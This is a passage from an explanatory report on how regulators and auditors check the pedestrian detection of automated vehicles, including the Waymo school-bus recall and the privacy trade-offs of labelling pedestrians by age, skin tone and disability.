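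Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits, and monitor performance continuously. These rules rely more on a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel UN text for countries that don't use type approval, including the United States, calls for simulation, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this text also avoids a single numerical pass mark.

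This flexibility is reasonable because a delivery robot and a motorway lorry need different evidence, and because carmakers can prepare for a fixed test. But a safety case can omit evidence about detecting children at night if neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thinks of it. The UN's draft guidance for assessors could prevent that by listing the slices to check. GlobalAutoRegs reported that the forum expected to adopt the guidance in November 2026. China, which took part in the negotiations, is preparing national rules with more detailed provisions.

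The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, in its original form, covers type approval of fully automated vehicles. It combines tests, including some with pedestrians, with an audit of the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in use. As one possible acceptance criterion, it suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. This criterion limits what Betschinske and colleagues call macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, rather than microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario. A manufacturer could meet it without estimating the risk to any particular group of pedestrians.

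Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than Waymo's baseline, which uses the average driver. The Act also requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform and lets it demand information from the companies responsible. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't require companies to report results by group, though the principles could.

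In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. The form has fields for lighting, the speed limit and the vehicle's speed before the crash, but not for a pedestrian's age. One report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also records whether the car was within its operational design domain. The written account may include details of the people involved. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. If the child had stepped back in time, the order would not have required a report, even if the detector had failed to detect the child at all.

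### Near misses, re-labelling and updates

Companies' near-miss logs usually save the sensor data when a car brakes hard or passes close to someone. Companies could learn more by also recording the distance at which the detector first reported each pedestrian. If the detector in a car going 40 km/h first reports a child at 10 m, that is too late for the car to stop, even if the child was never in its path. But a log built from the detector's output omits any pedestrian the detector never reported.

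To find those children, people have to label a random sample of recordings, including ones in which nothing seemed to happen. Suppose one ten-second clip in 1,000 shows a child at night. A 1% bound on the miss rate requires 299 such children if the detector misses none, and finding them would take about 299,000 clips, or 830 hours of video. Reviewers could save time by starting with clips in which the lidar recorded a small upright object, but they would still need a random sample of the rest, because the lidar may have missed the same children as the detector.

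Human reviewers miss people too. If two of them work separately, their overlap gives an estimate of how many people both overlooked. Suppose the first finds 280 people, the second finds 270, and 252 are on both lists. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{280 \times 270}{252} = 300$$

Together the two reviewers found 298 pedestrians, so there are probably two more that neither found. The number they both missed may be higher, since a child in dark clothes is hard for either reviewer to see.

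A software update can make all of this evidence out of date. Suppose the old detector missed 60 of 1,000 recorded children and the new one misses 55. The new detector may have found 20 of the children the old one missed and missed 15 whom the old one found, but the totals don't show this. If the update made no real difference, chance would produce a gap of five or more about half the time. The auditor should look at the 15 new misses. If most of them are children in wheelchairs, the update may have made the detector worse for a group that has little effect on the average.

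Retraining a detector changes its activations and confidence scores, so the company has to retest any monitor that uses them and recalibrate its threshold. If engineers use the same 1,000 recordings to choose every update, the detector will gradually become tuned to those recordings, so the auditor needs some that the developers have never seen.

### Checking a fix: Waymo and school buses

An update can also cause problems in a feature that nobody meant to change. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*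 (2025) and added that the sensors for detecting pedestrians had kept working, which would place the fault in prediction and planning.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Nobody issued a citation for it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

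According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had made the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, wrote to Waymo for NHTSA to ask whether it had done so.

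Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused these later incidents. The agency doesn't attribute them to perception or to any other cause. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

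The later incidents show that the cars still passed stopped buses, but "most" isn't precise enough to show how much the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened about 51 weeks after that. If the count covers the whole period and the cars met the same number of stopped buses each week, 85% of the incidents would fall after 17 November even if the fix did nothing. If the fix prevented 80% of the incidents that would otherwise have happened after that date, slightly more than half of the remaining total would still fall after it. School holidays and changes in the fleet's size would alter these figures.

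To measure the fix's effect, an auditor needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, both before and after the fix. The public has neither number, because the total count of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is weaker evidence than a count of violations, because a citation requires someone to record the event and the police to act on it. School districts can supply some of the evidence. Austin and Atlanta reported violations to the police, while Los Angeles had no documented incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Video from the buses is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on whether the car recognized the bus.

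### The dispute over recording skin tone, age and disability

Auditing a detector by group requires someone to label which group each pedestrian belongs to, and people on a public street haven't agreed to that. A skin-tone label can reveal ethnic origin, and a disability label is health information. EU data-protection law restricts the use of both much more than the use of age. A leak of street videos that record who uses a wheelchair, and where and when, could harm those people.

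Labels are also sometimes wrong, and errors do the most damage to the figures for small groups. Suppose a detector misses 25% of children and 5% of adults, and 300 of 10,000 people are children. Annotators mistake 10% of the children for adults and 2% of the adults for children. The "child" group then contains 270 children and 194 adults, and its measured miss rate is

$$\frac{270 \times 0.25 + 194 \times 0.05}{464} \approx 16.6\%$$

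The audit would report a gap of about 12 percentage points instead of 20. Skin tone is harder to label than age, because street lighting changes how it looks. Wilson and colleagues' annotators often disagreed with their own earlier labels.

Without labels for age and skin tone, nobody would have found the age gap in detection, and researchers could not have corrected the large skin-tone gap reported in 2023. A company that doesn't record these labels can't show that its detector treats groups equally.

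One compromise is to record what affects the sensor instead of who the person is: height, contrast with the background, posture, and visible aids such as a wheelchair or white cane. Engineers can act on these features directly, and a camera can't see most disabilities anyway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on equitable protection is taking a similar approach for people inside cars by preparing catalogues of body measurements. However, a performance gap with an unknown cause may not match any of the recorded features.

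Another option is to test with volunteers who describe themselves. A team could record them from a stationary car at set distances and light levels, and measure their skin tone with an instrument instead of judging it from a photograph. This solves the consent problem and removes most of the labelling error, but volunteers on a test track are a poor sample of people on real streets.

For real recordings, an independent body could hold the labels, run the detector and return only the totals for each group. The labels would never enter the car or the training data, and the body could delete them after the audit. The EU's AI Act similarly lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with limits on access and a duty to delete the data. But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars covered by type approval. To protect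 privacy, the auditing body might refuse to publish results for very small groups, which would hide those with the least evidence. It could still tell the regulator that a group had too few people to support any claim.

Age, skin tone and disability call for different approaches. The case for labelling age in ordinary test data is strong, because the measured gap in miss rates is large and the label is less sensitive. The evidence of such a gap is weak for skin tone, and periodic tests with volunteers would reveal a large disparity without the need to label everyone on the street. For disability, visible aids are usually enough to test the detector, but wheelchair users are so rare in street recordings that a company would have to seek them out.
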